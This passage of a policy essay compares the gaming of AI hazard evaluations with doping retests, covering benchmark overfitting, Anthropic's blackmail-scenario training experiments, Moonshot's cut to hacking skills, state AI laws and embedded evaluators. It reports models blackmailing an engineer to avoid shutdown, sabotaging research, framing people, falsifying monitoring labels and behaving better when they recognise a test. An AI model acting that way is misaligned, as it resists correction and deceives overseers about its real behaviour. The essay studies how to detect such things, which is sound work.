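Under the working criterion in the right-hand column, a reduction in hazard is real if it also shows on an independently built test that the developer had not seen. Otherwise, the result is fitted to the known test. Suppose a change to a model lowers its score on a known hacking test from 60% to 20%, but only from 60% to 55% on a new test of similar difficulty. Only 5 of the 40 points carried over, so about seven-eighths of the improvement was fitted to the known test.

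The new test has to measure the same hazard with tasks that aren't near-copies of the old ones. Otherwise, the effects of fitting the model to the old test could carry over to the new one. The new test also has to be suitably difficult, because a test that the model always passes or always fails can't show a change. Finally, the people who run it must make a serious effort, because new questions don't make up for careless testing.

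Even then, a lower score shows only that the model has improved on two tests instead of one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that evaluations such as Petri, the company's automated auditing tool, are only proxies for how models misbehave in the real world.

The criterion doesn't require anyone to establish what the developer intended, which is an advantage because fitting can easily happen by accident. Test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data. A team that tries 30 changes and keeps the ones that lower the hazard score will also keep some that work only on that test, even if everyone on the team wants a safer model. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which weakens known evaluations even when the developer does nothing.

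### Evidence from ordinary benchmarks

Most evidence of fitting comes from tests where a high score is good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

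To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was luck, but a company that could choose would have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Simulations also showed a gain from testing more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

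Singh and colleagues also examined training on material that resembles the test. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena: 0%, 30% or 70%. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the Arena, with another AI model judging the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

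| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against a rival model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. That is probably too strong, because a model could become much better at answering people's everyday questions without learning new facts, and its MMLU score would not rise. Many of the researchers also work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena ranking.

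Using a new test that closely matches an old one avoids the problem of comparing different skills. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, new school maths problems meant to match the popular test GSM8k in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old test. The leading models did about as well on both.

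New questions sometimes repeat old ones, however. Chatbot Arena receives questions from the public every day, and Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's questions therefore already has some of the next month's.

A more recent but looser example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in an independent British test of hacking ability, and in maths. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot had fitted K3 to the popular benchmarks, but K3 may also have been weaker at hacking and maths than at other things. We could distinguish these explanations only by testing K3 on fresh versions of the same benchmarks.

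### Evidence from hazard evaluations

Direct evidence from hazard evaluations is much thinner, and the best of it comes from one company's work on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its Claude models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers measured this behavior with three tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

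Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and the researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting worked much better, especially when there were more of them.

The researchers also tried training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

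| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the known tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on the known tests. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, which they had kept out of training. The model trained to give advice did better on this audit, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. They call training on such cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

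Anthropic had already used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases. This shows that a fitted result can reach a product people use. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Anthropic had improved other parts of its safety training by the time of Opus 4.5.

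The experiments are a better guide because the researchers started from the same model and changed the training data. Their main weakness is that Anthropic built both the known tests and the audit, so the two may share blind spots. An outsider's test might have found less improvement from the advice data too. The researchers also write that trying many variants of their training data was among the most important parts of the work. Choosing between variants by their scores on the same three tests can fit the data to those tests by accident, although the audit offers some protection against this.

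Anthropic experimented on models whose initial training had finished before it published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it. Other developers could take the same precaution. Anthropic also found that a known test can remain useful if nothing like it enters training. A model trained on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well resorted to blackmail 19% of the time instead of 65%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the improvement must have come from some more general lesson.

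In July 2026, Anthropic published four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. New scenarios evidently still reveal problems. But the case studies don't compare rates on an old test and a new one, so they can't show how much of any earlier improvement came from fitting models to the old test.

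All of this concerns how models behave. Evidence about dangerous abilities requires a developer to train a model with and without a safety measure and report both scores. Moonshot did this in October 2026, and Maier describes such a comparison as rare.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. During development, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used later in training. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

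Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for four models. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21 tasks.

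| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The fall from 90.5% to 81% is thus a difference between two builds of K3.1 Pro, not a change in one model over time. This is the right comparison, and K3 would be a poor baseline, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more late-stage training, which improved its hacking along with its other skills.

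Moonshot doesn't appear to have been trying to fit the test. It removed a broad category of material, and a developer who only wanted a low number could easily have got one below 81%. Moonshot could still have fitted the test by accident. If the removed material mostly concerned the kinds of flaw that Moonshot tests for, the model may have lost little of its ability to exploit other kinds.

The drop in the score may also be due to chance alone. All four scores exactly fit a test with 21 tasks. If each score is simply the share of tasks solved, the test must have had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63, unless it had more than about 200. If it had 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily be luck.

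The same goes for the ranking. Moonshot said it didn't want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The build without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model by only one task out of 21, and the released build fell below DeepSeek's model by only one task.

### How to tell removal from fitting

Outsiders could settle the question by testing both builds on about 200 software flaws that became public after both had finished training, including flaws in types of software that Moonshot's test leaves out. Both builds would get the same tools, time and number of attempts. That many tasks would give a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Moonshot reported. If the cuts removed some hacking ability, the released build should again do clearly worse. If the gap disappears, the original result was fitted to Moonshot's test or due to chance. Moonshot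 would have to let the evaluators use the build without the cuts, but would not have to publish that build.

If Moonshot refused, outsiders could still compare the released build with DeepSeek's model. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's own test. If it scored much higher than DeepSeek's model on several independent tests, that would suggest that its score on Moonshot's test was unusually low for its real ability.

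NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government evaluators tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it completed none of 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, while the strongest comparison models completed 20 on average. The evaluators could run the same benchmark on K3.1 Pro, and nobody seems to have published such a test yet. But Moonshot has known about ExploitBench since July at the latest, so a test on newly collected flaws would provide better evidence.

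The number of attempts matters too, since a real attacker can make more than three. If all the tasks were equally hard, Moonshot's figures would mean that the released build succeeds on about 43% of individual attempts and the other build on about 54%. With a fourth attempt, the released build would solve 89% of the tasks, almost as many as the other build solves in three. Some tasks are harder than others, so extra attempts would probably help less than this estimate suggests. Evaluators should still report how the score rises with the number of attempts.

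According to Constantin, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Evaluators who have the weights should also try to restore the ability. They could train the released build on a modest amount of security material and record how much training it needs to reach 90.5%. If a few days of training on rented computers were enough, the cuts would have reduced the hazard very little, even if the released build had done worse on every independent test.

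## Whether the prospect of later tests would deter AI developers

Moonshot's published weights for K3.1 Pro will be the same in ten years, so evaluators could retest the model whenever a better test appears. Urine samples don't keep as well. But an athlete whose old sample tests positive has broken the rules of sport, whereas a developer breaks no rule if its old model does badly on a new test.

Each term of the deterrence condition, including the chance of a retest, the delay, and the size of the loss, has a counterpart for a developer tempted to optimize a model against a known hazard evaluation.

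### Who holds the sample

Each analysis uses up some of an athlete's urine sample, and the rest slowly decays, but evaluators can copy a model's weights without loss and test them thousands of times.

The weights don't preserve everything, though. Most people use a model through a service that adds instructions, tools and filters, and the developer can change these at any time, so an evaluator who wants to know how a product behaved in March needs its settings from March. Only the developer's records show how the developer ran the original test, for example whether it tried ten versions and reported the lowest score.

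The chance of a retest depends mainly on who has the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run new tests without the developer's permission, and the developer can't take the copies back. This makes a retest more likely than it is for most athletes, whose stored samples may never be tested again.

The developer of a closed model has the only copy, as if athletes kept their own samples at home. Outsiders can test the model while it is on sale, but usually only through the public service, and they lose access when the developer withdraws it. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't entitle anyone else to test them. The prospect of later tests is therefore a weaker threat to developers of closed models than to athletes, even though a saved model is a better record than a stored sample.

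### Finding a hazard and proving an offence

Tests of old models will probably improve faster than tests for old drugs. Chemists often have to find a new metabolite for each steroid, whereas a better prompting method or a better set of hacking tools may work on every stored model. A stored model also can't have trained on questions written after its training ended.

A model may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this as a limitation of the company's case that its models are safe, along with the possibility that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

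Finding a dangerous ability in an old model would not by itself show that the developer did anything wrong, because there can be innocent explanations. Anti-doping rules avoid this problem by treating a prohibited drug in the sample as a violation, whatever the athlete intended. Suppose a model solved 20% of the tasks on a developer's hacking test in March, and solves 60% of a new set two years later. The developer may have fitted the model to score low on the first test, or the later evaluators may have had better tools.

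Evaluators could separate these explanations by rerunning the old test with the new tools. If the model now solves 60% of the old tasks too, the tools probably explain the difference. If it still solves only 20%, and the two sets are equally hard, fitting is the likelier explanation. Even then, the developer may have fitted the model by accident, and investigators would need training data, test logs or a witness to show that it did so knowingly.

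A later test is therefore more likely to reveal the hazard than a retest is to reveal a drug, but much less likely to prove a violation. This is probably the biggest weakness in the comparison with doping, because a developer can expect to lose little from a result that doesn't prove it broke a rule.

### A company that outlives its models

A developer could lose customers and investors, and it could also lose lawsuits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for a public share offering. OpenAI already faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which one of OpenAI's systems acted autonomously. That case is about harm rather than a misleading test, but such a test could become evidence in a similar case.

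Companies should also care more than athletes about a late penalty. A company doesn't retire, and seven years from now it can expect to be selling newer models to buyers who care about its reputation. If it is publicly traded, its share price can fall on the day of a bad result.

However, the people who make the decision may not stay that long. A manager with a launch date to meet may work for a competitor by the time anyone retests the model. Departures also help investigators, because former staff know how the company ran its tests and no longer depend on it for promotion. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that California lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting problems. But according to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators removed contractors from these protections, and contractors may do some of the testing.

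Competition works against deterrence. A developer who spends three months removing a hazard falls behind rivals who instead fit their models to the test, much as a clean athlete falls behind dopers. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack, and that executives had called for faster testing. Retests would ease this pressure only if they covered the rivals too.

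Late detection is also less useful for AI than in sport. Officials can give a medal to the right athlete years later, but no one can undo an attack that a model helped someone carry out, or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, and raising the penalty beyond that point would not deter it further.

### Six months or five years

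In a hypothetical example, a new model will earn its developer $20 million a month from its release until a successor replaces it, 18 months from now. The model has a dangerous ability, and removing it properly would delay the release by three months without delaying the successor. Tuning the model just to pass the known hazard test would cause no delay, so the developer would earn $60 million more that way.

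An evaluator has a 50% chance of retesting the model. A retest after six months has a 40% chance of exposing what the developer did, and a retest after five years has an 80% chance, because tests will have improved. If the evaluator exposes it, the developer pays a $1 million fine, loses $100 million in future business and must stop selling the model. The developer discounts the future at 10% a year.

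| Time of retest | Chance of being caught | Discount for delay | Lost sales of this model | Fine and lost future business | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 0.95 | $240 million | $101 million | $65 million |
| 5 years | 40% | 0.62 | $0 | $101 million | $25 million |

The early retest is half as likely to catch the developer, yet it is the only one that deters, because by year five there are no sales left to stop. Even if the later retest were certain to happen and succeed, the expected loss would be about $63 million, barely more than the gain.

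The early retest has this advantage only because someone can stop the sales. Without that power, the developer's expected loss from the early retest falls to about $19 million, less than from the five-year retest. The fine adds almost nothing in either case, so a developer who had only the fine to fear would ignore both retests.

An athlete who fails a retest can be banned from future competitions. A comparable penalty for AI developers would delay their next model, which would make them fear late retests much more. No AI law in force in an American state seems to provide for such a penalty.

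### What American law would punish

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their framework.

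Another analysis for the California Legislature lists what can lead to a fine: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, or breaking the company's own framework. A bad result on a later test is not on the list, but it could still lead to a fine if it helped show that an earlier safety claim was misleading.

That would be hard to prove. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who had honestly run the standard tests could point to this exemption even if a later test showed that the model had been dangerous. A developer who had trained the model on the test's own questions would have a weaker defence, but someone would first have to discover that it had done so.

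The state may find it easier to act on a broken promise in a developer's framework, because it would not have to show that any statement was misleading. For example, a developer might have promised in its framework to test each model with strong tools and many attempts, while its logs record one attempt with weak tools. The risk of such action gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

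New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance industry. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says a new state office will be able to make rules. It is unclear whether these rules could require developers to store their models or accept retests.

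Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same maximum fines as in New York and a ban on misleading statements, with an exception for good faith. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements. This is different from checking whether the company's models are dangerous.

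Two smaller provisions in Illinois may matter more for retesting. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part, which gives later testers a definite record to compare with their own findings. Developers must also keep the unredacted version of what they publish for five years. That is half as long as anti-doping agencies may store urine samples, but several times as long as a model's commercial life.

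At the federal level there is only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee all this.

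President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Rule | Would a bad later result alone be an offence? | Would a misleading safety claim be an offence? | Largest fine |
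|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, unless reasonable and made in good faith | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, with a good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No | No | None |

These fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for the smallest of them, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. New York originally set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California also cut its maximum, from $10 million to $1 million. In the invented example, even a $30 million fine would not have made the five-year retest a deterrent.

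A retest may have more legal force while the model is still on sale, because a developer who repeats an old safety claim after seeing a bad result will find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith. Five years later, the developer has probably stopped making claims about the model, and the state may have run out of time to sue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who can look at whatever they choose is the closest thing to an unknown test. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Someone who can read the training data can see whether it resembles the test, which helps in detecting fitted results.

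The evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

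METR had already reviewed companies from a greater distance. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the updated review anticipated. An outsider's review can thus lead to a correction without any legal penalty.

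In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

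Evaluators who can't tell a safe model from one that hides its dangers face a problem like that of interpreting a low rate of positive doping tests, which could come from clean athletes or weak laboratories. A developer has little to fear from such evaluators, which weakens the threat of an unknown test. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

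With more access, METR came closer to a true retest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back in November at models from mid-July. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI speeding up AI research. The delay was less than four months, far shorter than in any Olympic retest programme. METR re-examined the evidence for Anthropic's judgement rather than running a hidden test, so any error it found would be one of judgement, which is different from fitting a model to an evaluation.

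With more access, METR also saw more that it couldn't publish. In the main assessment that accompanied this review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions mattered, but readers could not check most of its reasoning.

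The blogger SE Gyges thinks such arrangements cannot restrain a company at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

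The point about authority seems right. An athlete who refuses a doping test commits a violation, so the agency's access does not depend on the athlete's goodwill. A developer who ended its agreement with METR would suffer some embarrassment, but apparently no fine. The point about ties is a weaker argument against embedding anyone, since companies could invite several organisations, as OpenAI has done. Although six people can't read everything, the arrangement probably raises the chance that a manager who wanted to train on a hazard test would get caught, because the manager doesn't know what they will read.

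### Safer models or fewer published tests

Supporters of hidden or later tests can argue that if developers don't know the questions, they can't fit the model to them, so the safest way to pass is to remove the tested ability altogether. Anthropic's blackmail experiments give this some support because only the more general training also improved results on a broader audit. But they don't show that fear of such an audit would lead a company to choose that training.

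The prospect of later tests might instead lead developers to reveal less. Every published safety claim gives later evaluators something to disprove. If a bad retest could bring a lawsuit, a company's lawyers might recommend making vaguer claims, running fewer voluntary tests and deleting old weights promptly. An athlete can't respond this way, because the anti-doping agency decides when to take the sample.

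The good-faith exemptions could make this worse. A developer who looked hard for a hazard and played down what it found has more to fear from investigators than one who barely looked. California also requires the claim to be reasonable, which would help somewhat if courts decide that a claim based on weak testing is unreasonable.

It is hard to say which effect would be larger, since no one seems to have tried a programme of this kind or modelled one on the storage of doping samples. It probably depends on what the rule punishes. A rule that punished every bad later result would give developers a strong reason to publish little. A better rule would punish developers for deleted weights, missing logs and concealed test results. It would be more lenient with those who report a bad result before an evaluator finds it, so that careful testing would protect them.

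### Designing a programme of later tests

Evaluators should announce that later tests will take place and publish how many models they retest, so that developers don't have to guess the odds from a vague warning. It is also hard for a company to respond to a review without knowing its rules. In September, a group that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish the federal government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced AI models.

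The questions should stay secret, at least until the retest is over. It makes sense to name the hazards in advance, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, because Lazear's model of exams and speeding suggests that hiding the whole subject of a test works poorly when the penalty is small. A trusted third party could check the questions beforehand, so that developers wouldn't have to take the evaluator's word that the test was fair. Evaluators would also need a way to put the questions to the model without showing them to the developer, which is difficult if the model runs only on the developer's computers.

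Retests should begin within months and then continue. In the invented example, if a second retest at one year had a 25% chance of catching a developer who had escaped the first, the total expected loss would rise from $65 million to about $105 million. Adding the five-year retest would bring it to about $120 million, so late tests are worth having even after earlier ones. They also cost little if someone has kept the weights. The last two totals assume that escaping one retest doesn't make a developer more likely to escape the next, so they are too high if all the retests use similar methods.

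Finally, the penalty has to reduce what the developer gains. The most direct way is to let a regulator suspend sales, but this does nothing once the model is obsolete. For late retests, the developer could deposit part of its earnings and get the money back only if no retest exposed a fitted result, much like the pension fund proposed for athletes. For the five-year retest in the example to deter by itself, the deposit would have to be about $141 million, or 39% of the model's total earnings.

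Few companies would voluntarily accept such a large deposit, and a young company might not survive it. With the early retests in place, a much smaller deposit would be enough. The evidence for deposits is also limited, since the fund in Wu's laboratory experiment did only slightly better than ordinary fines.
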